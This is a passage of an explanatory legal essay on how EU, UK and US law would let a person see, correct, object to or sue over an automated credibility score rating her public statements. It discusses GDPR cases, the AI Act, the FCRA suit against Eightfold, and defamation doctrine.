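Disclosure is a better response to paid complaints than a ban. A busy person may reasonably pay someone to assemble the 2024 housing release and a cover letter, and the release is equally good evidence whoever sends it. The payer's identity matters more when a landlords' association funds challenges to Miller's accepted statements. The scorer could publish the payer's name and, for each verdict the association gets reviewed, recheck one of Miller's rejected statements, chosen at random.

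Small scorers could also get an exemption. Small and micro enterprises do not have to cooperate with the EU's outside bodies, according to the Czech telecoms regulator's page *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. An exemption would protect a two-person scorer from the minister, but it would leave Miller with no outside appeal if a large company showed that scorer's ratings to millions of people. The large company could then pay for the appeals.

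Publishing the full file for every verdict would cut much of the work of handling appeals, because the scorer could answer a repeated dispute with a link and reopen it only for new evidence or an error in the earlier review. A disputed verdict should stay visible until someone has reviewed it, so that nobody benefits just by filing an appeal. If the staff fall behind, the scorer should stop issuing new verdicts until they catch up, not delete old ones.

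## European rights against automated scores

A scorer that offers appeals voluntarily can stop offering them when they become expensive. If Miller lived in Dublin, she could also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. It also covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behavior of people inside it, so it would probably cover an American scorer that collected her posts.

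### How the GDPR treats a score

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, and lists "reliability" as an example. A track-record score is meant to measure reliability, so it almost certainly counts as profiling. Profiling is allowed, but the scorer needs a legal ground for it. Since Miller never consented, the scorer would probably claim a "legitimate interest" in informing the public, but her own interests can outweigh that.

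Miller's statements remain protected even though she made them in public. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that this includes other people's opinions and assessments of that person. Miller's posts, the verdicts on them and her score are therefore all her personal data.

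Some of Miller's statements get extra protection. Her claim that rent control has made the housing shortage worse reveals a political opinion, and the GDPR generally prohibits processing data that reveal one. There is an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", which would cover her column but not a post from a locked account or a remark recorded at dinner. In 2024 the CJEU held that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not let Meta use other data about his orientation. Similarly, the exception probably would not cover a scorer that worked out from Miller's columns which party she votes for.

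The exception for public statements doesn't apply to solely automated decisions with serious effects. Those decisions can use political opinions only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### Access and explanation

Miller can ask the scorer what data it holds about her and get a free copy, normally within a month. The scorer may have to contact her before she asks. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the duty to inform people about data obtained from elsewhere also covers data that a company generates itself, which would include verdicts. The duty has an exception for disproportionate effort, but a scorer that has indexed years of Miller's posts can presumably find her email address.

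People subject to solely automated decisions have a right to an explanation of how the system works, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is the leading case on what that right requires. A mobile phone operator refused to give a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, so the Vienna court hearing her case suspected that the information she had been given was wrong.

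An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have had to list other scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. It did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but the court in Vienna could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the assessment sent to the phone company differed from the one CK had seen, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

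A scorer therefore couldn't satisfy Miller's right by sending her its model's full instructions. It may have more trouble with the words "actually applied", because models' written reasons can be unreliable and the company in Vienna got into difficulty over an explanation that didn't fit the result.

The Court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider too weak to overturn a decision. Miller could get an explanation that satisfies the law and still have little to contest the verdict with. They argue that the GDPR already gives people more than this:

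- The right to express a point of view should let a person submit evidence that the system left out.
- The duty to correct inaccurate data should let her see the data recorded about her.
- The right to an explanation should arguably include tests with altered inputs and the results of equally good models.

The case for a right to see the data is strong, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* confirms that the ordinary right of access lets people check whether their data are correct. The right to submit evidence also follows easily from the GDPR's wording. A right to the tests and the other models' results is more doubtful. Freiesleben and colleagues rely partly on a passage in the GDPR's preamble about using suitable statistics and minimising errors, and preambles don't create rights by themselves. However, the CJEU has used that passage to decide what safeguards national laws authorising automated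 decisions must contain.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. Miller might never see how a scorer weights her statements, but the regulator could check whether the weights matched what the scorer had told her.

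### Whether a verdict can be inaccurate

Miller can demand that the scorer correct inaccurate data, but it is less clear when a judgment counts as inaccurate. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam for the fourth time in 2009. After challenging the result without success, he asked the accountancy institute for all the data it held on him. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it said was not personal data. The Irish data protection commissioner declined to investigate.

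The CJEU held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that he couldn't use the right to correction to fix his wrong answers afterwards. Whether data are accurate depends on what they are for, and an exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time, mistakes included. By the same reasoning, Miller can't use this right to change the record of what she said on a podcast in 2024.

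The judgment gives three examples of what would be inaccurate, and each has a close equivalent in a scorer's files.

| Inaccuracy in an exam | Inaccuracy in Miller's record |
|---|---|
| Someone mixes up the scripts, and the candidate gets another person's answers | The other Ruth Miller's posts appear under her name |
| Lost cover sheets leave the candidate's answers incomplete | The software drops "They are wrong" after the sentence about the landlords |
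| A comment doesn't record what the examiner thought | The model labels her statement accurate, and the database stores "false" |

None of the examples in *Nowak* covers an examiner who marked a right answer wrong. On a narrow reading of the case, a "false" verdict is accurate data if it correctly records the model's conclusion, even if that conclusion is mistaken. Miller could then have recording errors corrected, but not errors in the evidence, such as a missed source.

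A broader reading seems better. An examiner's comment records the examiner's opinion, whereas a verdict of "false" is meant to inform readers that a statement was untrue. The CJEU judges the accuracy of data by its purpose, and a verdict of "false" on a true statement fails at that purpose. This argument works well for the 4,000 homes and less well for the label "misleading", which is closer to an examiner's opinion. *Nowak* doesn't settle the matter. It concerned the law that preceded the GDPR, although the accuracy rule is nearly the same in both.

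The court also held that exam questions are not the candidate's data. A scorer's general rules, such as weighting statements by audience, are probably not Miller's data either, so the right to correction wouldn't cover them.

While the scorer checks a disputed entry, Miller can demand that it restrict its use of that entry. This could remove a verdict from public view before anyone has reviewed it, and a minister with 90 "false" verdicts could try to hide them all. To keep the verdicts public, the scorer would have to rely on exceptions for other people's rights and important public interests, or on the protection for journalism. If Miller wins, the scorer must tell everyone who received the entry from it about the change, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

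The CJEU thought that an exam candidate might be able to have his answers and the examiner's comments destroyed once nobody could challenge the exam any more. A scorer can keep its verdicts for longer because it still uses them. But if it halves their weight every two years, a ten-year-old verdict has only one thirty-second the weight of a new one, and the scorer would struggle to justify keeping Miller's name on it.

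### Objecting to the whole score

If the scorer relies on a legitimate interest, Miller can object to the scoring for reasons related to her particular situation. The scorer must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. Under the old law that applied to Nowak, the person objecting had to show compelling grounds.

Miller can object even where she can't get a correction, because she doesn't have to show that any verdict is wrong. She could argue that she is a freelancer, that editors use the score to choose contributors, and that 40 statements are too few to support a ranking. A minister would have a much weaker case, since voters have a strong interest in whether ministers tell the truth. The CJEU accepted in *Nowak* that an exam candidate has a legitimate interest in keeping his answers and the examiner's comments from being published. That ruling gives Miller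 less support because exam answers are private, while she chose to publish her columns.

### When a score is itself a decision

The strongest protection is in Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A scorer could argue that it only supplies a number and makes no decisions.

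After a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company, what information it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets a loan. The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the credit agency that scored OQ, would have owed her no explanation, and the bank usually couldn't have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According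 to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22.

The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an automated decision can be unlawful even if the person never objects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain similar safeguards. The right to contest therefore applies to decisions within an exception. If no exception applies, Miller can complain to the regulator that the decision should never have been made.

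The judgment sets no threshold for how heavily a customer must rely on a score before the score itself counts as a decision. An events company that turned away 95 of every 100 low-scoring speakers would resemble OQ's bank, but one that turned away 55 might not. The scorer can't tell which kind of customer it has unless its contracts require customers to report how they use the scores, so it would have good reason to include that requirement.

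### The exemption for journalism

Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to exempt journalism from many of the regulation's rules where that is necessary. The exemptions differ from country to country. Irish law exempts a publisher from a rule if complying would be incompatible with exercising freedom of expression.

The operator of a scoring website could reasonably claim to be doing journalism. In 2008 the CJEU considered a Finnish company that had published the incomes of about 1.2 million taxpayers in a magazine and also supplied them by text message. The court held that journalism means disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public by any medium, and that a company doesn't have to be a news organisation to practise it. A site that rates politicians' statements and shows its evidence seems to fit that description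 at least as well as a list of incomes.

The Finnish courts then decided that publishing the whole tax database was not journalism, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that stopping the company had not violated its freedom of expression. That outcome should worry anyone who scores all frequent posters, because using software to rank 200,000 accounts looks more like publishing the database than like making an editorial choice to rate a few hundred politicians and columnists.

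Some countries protect publishers more than others. Swedish sites that let users search for other people's criminal records have obtained publishing certificates, which give them constitutional protection against much of data protection law. Critics dispute whether EU law allows this. A scorer might therefore choose to operate from a country with stronger protections for publishers.

Even a genuine journalist is exempt only where journalism requires it. A scorer couldn't do its work if it had to ask a minister's permission before rating his promises. Removing another woman's posts from Miller's record wouldn't interfere with that work, so the scorer should probably have to remove them even if it is exempt from much else. The exemption also applies more clearly to the scorer's public website than to a data feed it sells to employers, because an employer who buys Miller's score is using it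 to screen her, not to inform the public.

### The AI Act

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring by companies as well as governments. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or unrelated to the setting the data came from.

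A score built from years of public statements could easily count as an evaluation of social behaviour, so the legal outcome depends on how the person is then treated. A newspaper that consulted Miller's housing score before commissioning a column on housing would be using it in a related setting, but a landlord who refused her a flat because of it would not. If she lost a contract over one careless remark about football, she could argue that the treatment was unrelated and disproportionate.

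The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them and are made using certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems for choosing job applicants and evaluating workers. An applicant or worker can ask the employer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a manager made the final decision.

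The right to explanation was due to start on August 2, 2026. The amendment that postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems has been in force since July, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes, and most of those rules now start on December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's high-risk list. The right to explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so an employee might struggle to use it before then. The amendment did not delay the ban on social scoring.

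### Changes to the rule on automated decisions

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to list when automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the change as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

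The proposed change to Article 22 may not survive. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text that the member states discussed in the Council appeared to drop it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but still has to negotiate with Parliament and the Commission. KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Until the three institutions agree, Article 22 stays as it is.

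The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026 an organisation there has been able to automate a significant decision without meeting one of the three exceptions. It must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, contest the result and get a human to intervene. These safeguards apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

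Britain still applies the older, stricter rules to decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data such as political opinions. These rules would often cover a track-record score, because verdicts on a columnist's claims about rent control, immigration or taxes reveal her views on them. To use the looser rules, a British employer would have to leave such statements out of the score, so a political columnist's score would cover very little of her work.

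### A website, an employer and an agency

Suppose a public website shows Miller's score of 70 and does nothing else with it. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, because no particular person draws strongly on the score to decide anything about her. She has the rights of access, correction and objection, subject to any journalism exemption in her country. She could insist that the other Ruth Miller's posts be removed, but she might have to argue to get a wrong verdict corrected. Article 22 could apply if an advertising company's software automatically dropped every site whose author scored below 75. Losing that income could be a serious effect for a freelancer, and by the reasoning in *OQ v Land Hessen* the scorer itself would have made a decision about her.

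An employer's tool is easier to challenge. Suppose a research institute uses software to score its economists' forecasts and automatically denies promotion to anyone below 75. Denying a promotion is probably serious enough for Article 22, and the institute would struggle to find an exception. Employees can't easily refuse their employer, so their consent seldom counts as free. The automation also isn't necessary for the employment contract, since a director can read the forecasts. The Commission's proposal would have weakened this argument about necessity.

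The institute could avoid Article 22 by having a director make each decision, but only if she really considers the file and doesn't just approve the software's answer every time. Because the institute built the tool, it couldn't refer Miller's questions to a supplier, and it could review the verdicts and change the promotion decision in the same appeal.

Government agencies face the most restrictions. A ministry that uses scores to decide which reporters get passes to its briefings, for example, can't claim the journalism exemption, and it can't rely on a legitimate interest when carrying out its official tasks. An automatic refusal would need a law that authorised it and contained safeguards. Because the scores draw on political statements, that law would also have to serve a substantial public interest.

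If an official made the decisions instead, the AI Act's ban on social scoring could still apply. Refusing Miller a pass to a housing briefing because of what she had said about foreign policy would come close to the treatment in unrelated contexts that the Act forbids. The ministry could limit itself to her statements about housing, but many of those criticise its own figures. If the model had used those figures to mark her wrong, the ministry would be excluding her for disagreeing with it.

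## What United States law can require of a credibility score

If Ruth Miller lived in Cleveland instead of Dublin, no general law would let her see, correct or object to her score, because the United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR. California lets its residents correct the data that businesses hold on them, but its law excludes most of what people have made public themselves. Miller would have to rely on laws written for credit bureaus and newspapers. If Congress or a state tried to give her more rights, the scorer could invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press.

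### When a score is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act would help Miller most, since it would make the scorer handle disputes the way a credit bureau must, but it applies only if her score is a consumer report. *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* (Sagafi, Aaronson and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of a consumer report as any communication of information by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's credit or on their "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". The information must also be used, expected to be used, or collected for use as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose the Act lists.

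A score for how reliable Miller's statements have been plainly bears on her general reputation, and probably on her character. Whether the Act covers the score therefore depends mostly on who issues it and what people use it for.

A website that shows Miller's score of 70 to curious readers isn't helping anyone decide whether she is eligible for something, but if the same company sells the score to employers who screen applicants, it probably is. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's definition of a consumer report includes expected uses, so the company can't avoid the Act by ignoring how its customers use the score. In 2012 Spokeo, a people-search website, paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed its profiles to recruiters without following the Act. Spokeo had added a notice that it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the FTC considered this insufficient.

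The issuer must also be a consumer reporting agency, which the Act defines as a person who, for fees or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply reports to third parties. A hobbyist with a free leaderboard probably doesn't qualify. Nor does a research institute that scores its own economists, because it supplies no reports to third parties. The National Law Review also describes an exemption for information solely about "transactions or experiences" between the person and whoever makes the report, which would normally cover a former employer's own account of her work.

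Miller has a further problem because she is a freelancer. The Act covers reports for evaluating someone for employment, promotion, reassignment or retention "as an employee", and some courts have read those words to exclude independent contractors. An editor who bought her score to choose columnists might therefore have no duties to her under the Act.

| How people use the score | Is it a consumer report? |
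|---|---|
| Readers look it up on a public website | Probably not |
| Employers buy it to screen job applicants | Probably |
| An employer scores its own staff with its own tool | Probably not |
| An employer scores applicants with a vendor's software | Disputed in the Eightfold case |
| An editor buys it to choose freelancers | Uncertain |
| An advertiser buys it to choose websites | Probably not |

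### The Eightfold case

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in California on behalf of everyone in the United States whom it had scored for a job. Eightfold sells software that scores applicants from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, by how well they match a job. According to the complaint, it has more than 100 customers, including Microsoft, Morgan Stanley and Starbucks. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied to PayPal for two senior product jobs in December 2025. Bhaumik, a project manager, applied to Microsoft. Neither got an interview, and Microsoft sent Bhaumik an automated rejection for one job two days after she applied.

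The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold combines an applicant's résumé with the employer's records, its own store of profiles and data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, then adds inferences about the applicant's attitudes and intelligence. They don't identify a particular mistake in their scores, which they never saw. The National Law Review reports that Kistler told the New York Times she gets no feedback and so "can't address the issues".

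Their first claim is that Eightfold broke the federal Act by selling reports without making employers certify that they would follow the rules on hiring. Their second is a similar claim under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, and their third is that the same conduct was an unfair business practice. The law firm Fox Rothschild explains that the federal rules on "investigative" reports apply only when someone gathers information through personal interviews, while California's apply to information gathered "through any means". Software that reads a person's posts fits California's rules much better.

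The rules on hiring would help Miller if she applied for a staff job. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before it obtains a consumer report on her. If it then intends to reject her even partly because of the report, it must first send her a copy and a summary of her rights. A bank can refuse a loan before explaining why, but Miller could point out the other Ruth Miller's posts before an employer rejected her.

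Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* argues that these duties can apply whether a recruiter, a simple rule or a machine-learning model uses the report. In Europe, by contrast, an employer can avoid Article 22 by having a manager seriously consider each file.

In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it makes software that employers use internally and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The company has also said that its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* quotes its denial that it scrapes "social media and the like". The plaintiffs dispute this, and a judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally has to assume that their factual allegations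 are true.

Some commentators find Eightfold's argument persuasive. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* compares the company to a seller of database software, which doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in the product. The article would leave the question to legislators. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) is more cautious. It suggests that courts may treat the software as an internal tool if most of the data come from the employer, but notes that predictive reports have sometimes counted as consumer reports.

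A track-record scorer would have a weaker defence than Eightfold. Miller didn't submit her posts with an application, and her prospective employer doesn't supply them. The scorer collects them itself, judges them by its own standards, and can sell the same score to every customer. Eightfold describes its score as a match between one candidate and one job, not a stand-alone rating. So a win for Eightfold wouldn't necessarily protect a company that sold credibility scores, while a win for the applicants would put such a company at serious legal risk.

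The case moved to federal court and was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). On October 1, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still treated the consumer-report question as undecided.

### The withdrawn guidance on worker scores

The plaintiffs' theory had official support for a while. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a circular on background reports and algorithmic scores at work. Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) quotes the agency's view that the Act "often" governs scores that employers get from third parties and use to hire, promote, reassign or retain people. The CFPB also said in the circular that a company could become a consumer reporting agency by collecting consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers.

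In 2011 the FTC said that a company is not assembling or evaluating information if it merely sells software that the buyer uses to do so. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Warns of FCRA Implications* (2024) notes that the CFPB disagreed in a footnote. The disagreement is now central to the Eightfold case, and both positions have some merit. A spreadsheet's maker shouldn't become a credit bureau because an employer runs a formula on its own applicants. But a vendor whose model was trained on more than a billion other people's career histories contributes much more than a formula.

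The Trump administration withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The withdrawal didn't change the Act, so courts can still reach the same conclusion, but plaintiffs now have to persuade a judge without the agency's support.

They can also point to the 1970 debate in Congress, in which a speaker warned that people's lives could be reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in a "stolid and unthinking machine" that might ruin a person's reputation and make him unemployable. This shows that Congress had computerised judgments of people in mind, but it doesn't settle who counts as an agency.

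### Showing concrete harm

A person can't sue in federal court merely because a scorer broke a rule. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins complained that Spokeo's profile of him wrongly said he was wealthy, was married and had a graduate degree. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show a concrete injury even when Congress has given him a right to sue, and remarked that a wrong zip code would rarely cause such an injury. An appeals court later found Robins's injury concrete enough, since employers might rely on such details.

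*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made the rule stricter. TransUnion had compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked those who matched. A car dealer saw the mark on Sergio Ramirez's report and refused to sell him a car. He sued for himself and 8,184 other people. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue for the inaccuracy, but the other 6,332 could not. The majority reasoned that a false file nobody else has seen does no harm, like an insulting letter that is never sent.

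Suppose the scorer put posts by another Ruth Miller in Miller's record. If an employer had bought the score, she would resemble the 1,853 class members in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* who had standing to seek damages because TransUnion had sent their misleading credit reports to third parties. If the score sat unsold in a database, she would resemble the 6,332 who lacked standing because their reports had not been sent, even though anyone could order her score tomorrow. Her chance of a federal remedy would therefore depend on whether the scorer had sold her score.

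Eightfold's applicants face a related difficulty because they complain mainly about missing notices and certifications. They can argue that they lost the chance to correct a report before a rejection, but they may have trouble showing what they would have corrected. If a federal court found no concrete harm, it would normally send the case back to state court instead of ending it. The applicants may have a better chance there. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports a state ruling that plaintiffs under the Act need no concrete injury in California's courts, though other California appeal judges disagree.

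Companies fight over this because they could owe large sums. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation without proof of financial loss, so a company that wilfully mishandled reports on 10,000 people could owe $1 million to $10 million, plus punitive damages. California's law sets a $10,000 minimum for an individual who sues, but its text excludes class actions from that minimum.

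### Whether a verdict is fact or opinion

If the score is not a consumer report, Miller's main remedy is a defamation suit. She must show that the scorer was at fault in publishing a false statement of fact about her that damaged her reputation.

The leading case on what counts as fact, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), also concerned an accusation of dishonesty. Michael Milkovich, a high-school wrestling coach in Ohio, testified at a hearing about a brawl at a match. A newspaper columnist wrote that anyone at the match knew in his heart that Milkovich had lied. The Supreme Court refused to create a separate exemption from defamation law for opinion. The test is whether a statement implies something that evidence could prove false. "In my opinion, Jones is a liar" can still be defamatory, because it implies that Jones has lied. Exaggeration that nobody would take literally remains protected.

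By this test, calling Miller's claim about the 4,000 homes "false" looks like a statement of fact, since building records can show whether the label is right. Calling it "misleading" is much closer to opinion, and an overall score is harder to classify.

In 2007, two Seattle lawyers sued Avvo, a website that rated lawyers from 1 to 10, arguing that its ratings were arbitrary and misleading. Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the suit, holding that the First Amendment protected the ratings as opinions. Avvo calculated them with a formula, but people at Avvo had decided how much weight to give experience, awards and disciplinary records, and a reader would understand that others might weigh them differently.

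Miller's complaint that the scorer weights her remarks by audience would probably fail for the same reason. But unlike Avvo's rating, "70 percent of her statements were accurate" could reasonably be read as a count. If she could show that the true figure was 85 percent and that specific wrong verdicts caused the gap, a court could check her claim. Her argument would be easier to make if the scorer advertised its objectivity. Forethought advises scorers to publish their method and present a score as only that method's output. Following this advice should help a scorer in court, because readers who can see what went into a score are less likely to assume it rests on hidden facts.

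Fact-checkers have already benefited from the opinion defence. The television journalist John Stossel sued Meta and the group Science Feedback over labels on two of his videos about climate change, including "partly false". In 2022 a federal judge in California ruled against him, reasoning that calling a process fact-checking doesn't turn its conclusion into a statement of objective fact. The judge also rejected his argument that the checkers had attributed to him a claim he never made. California makes plaintiffs who lose at this early stage of a speech case pay the other side's legal fees, so a freelancer who sued would take a considerable risk.

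Miller also bears the burden of proof, because a plaintiff who sues a news organisation over a statement on a matter of public concern has to prove that the statement was false. If the city had lost its 2024 building register, she would lose her defamation case over the 4,000 homes, whereas in a credit dispute the missing register would count in her favour.

### The actual-malice rule

Public officials must also prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or showed "reckless disregard" for whether it was. The Supreme Court set this rule in a case brought by L. B. Sullivan, a police commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama. He sued the New York Times over an advertisement that criticised his department's treatment of civil rights protesters and got several details wrong. Two Alabama courts ruled for him, as the National Constitution Center's *Another challenge to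 a landmark Supreme Court free press decision* recounts, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in 1964. It later extended the rule to public figures.

A private person usually has to prove only carelessness to recover for actual losses. Courts treat people who enter a public controversy as public figures on that subject, so Miller is probably a public figure on housing but may be a private person on football. The actual-malice rule would then apply to the verdicts on housing, which matter most to her career.

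On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the *Sullivan* rule, as Whitehurst (2026) reported in *Supreme Court won't revive Alan Dershowitz's $300 million suit against CNN*. Alan Dershowitz had sued CNN over its coverage of remarks he made while defending Donald Trump in the 2020 impeachment trial. Lower courts found no evidence that CNN's journalists had known their account was false or doubted it. Only Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would have heard the case, according to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press precedent*.

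Techdirt's *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* (2026) welcomes the refusal. The Federalist's *NYT Legal Loss Underscores SCOTUS's Need To Fix Defamation Doctrine* (2026) disagrees, citing Thomas's 2019 argument that little historical evidence connects the rule to the original meaning of the First Amendment. The refusal sets no precedent, so the Court could still reconsider the rule, but four justices would have to vote to hear a case and five to change the rule.

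The rule is hard to apply to an AI scorer because it depends on what the publisher believed. A scorer that judges hundreds of statements in an afternoon may have no employee who formed any belief about Miller's. Suppose six of ten models called her statement false, four called it accurate, and the site displayed only "false". A person who saw that split and published anyway might have had serious doubts, which can amount to recklessness. If nobody looked, Miller has less evidence of recklessness, so not looking seems to put the scorer in a better legal position.

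Disputing the score could strengthen Miller's case. Once she has sent the original housing release, the scorer can't say that nobody knew of the problem. Courts generally judge actual malice at the time of publication, and *Sullivan* held that refusing a retraction was not enough to prove it. But if the scorer recalculates and reissues her score every month, she could argue that each version is a new publication by someone who had seen the evidence. In some states, a person who never asks for a correction also gives up some damages, so she has good reason to write to the scorer before she hires a lawyer.

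### Suits over false statements by AI

The early American cases on AI and defamation have left much unsettled. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the Georgia radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. The judge relied on the chatbot's warnings that it made mistakes, the journalist's disbelief of the answer, and the absence of fault or any real loss.

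A scorer could copy OpenAI's warnings, but it could rely on little else from the Walters case. The false accusation against Walters reached one sceptical reader, while a scorer publishes its verdicts to anyone and wants readers to believe them. A warning that verdicts may be wrong is also hard to reconcile with labelling a statement "false".

Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, had a problem much like Miller's. Microsoft's Bing combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted of conspiring to wage war against the United States. The educator sued Microsoft in 2023, and a judge sent the case to arbitration because of Microsoft's terms of use. Miller has no contract with her scorer, but if she has to create an account to file a dispute, the terms might contain an arbitration clause, so she should read them before accepting them.

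Other cases show how companies respond to people with money or a following. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 after its chatbot linked him to the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in AI. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over an AI Overview, the summary above its search results, which wrongly said the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. Starbuck's settlement sets no precedent that a little-known columnist could rely on.

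Scorers probably can't rely on Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, because their own systems write the verdicts. A site that only displays another company's score has a stronger claim to protection. Techdirt reports that a German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, reasoning that they were Google's own words. American courts don't have to follow that ruling, but its reasoning applies even more clearly to a scorer, which doesn't attribute its verdict on Miller's statement to anyone else.

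### What the First Amendment allows a legislature to require

A legislature might want to spare people these lawsuits by giving them a right to reply. Florida tried this in 1913 with a law that required a newspaper that attacked a political candidate's character or record to print his reply free, as prominently as the attack. Refusal was a crime. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader who was running for the state legislature. The newspaper refused to print his replies, and he sued.

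The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). The Court took seriously the complaint that a few companies controlled most of the news, but it reasoned that printing replies would cost newspapers money and take up space, that editors might avoid controversy to escape the duty, and that deciding what to print belongs to editors. The last two objections would apply in full to a law that forced a public scoring site to display Miller's 100-word statement. The cost objection would be weaker because web space is nearly free.

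*Tornillo* doesn't rule out every law requiring a correction. In a concurrence, Justice William Brennan wrote that the decision didn't address laws that let people who prove a defamatory falsehood demand a retraction. A state might therefore be able to make a scorer correct a verdict, but Miller would first have to prove in court that it was false and defamatory.

Two states came closer to a general right to contest in 2021, when they regulated social media companies. Florida required large platforms to give users a thorough explanation for removing a post. Texas required notice, reasons and an appeal that the platform had to decide within 14 business days. One federal appeals court found Florida's explanation rule too burdensome for companies that make millions of such decisions, while another upheld the Texas rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments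 and sent the cases back for fuller analysis. Relying on *Tornillo*, it also said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression.

Publishing a verdict is more clearly expression than moderating content is, so a public scorer should have a stronger First Amendment claim than Facebook. Automation might weaken that claim. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the result in *Moody*, asked whether a platform that hands its decisions to an AI has made an expressive choice. A scorer could answer that people chose the standards, the sources and the labels. That answer works well for truth-bot, which publishes detailed instructions, but less well for someone who asks a model to rate 200,000 strangers and posts the ratings without review.

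### Why credit reports get less protection

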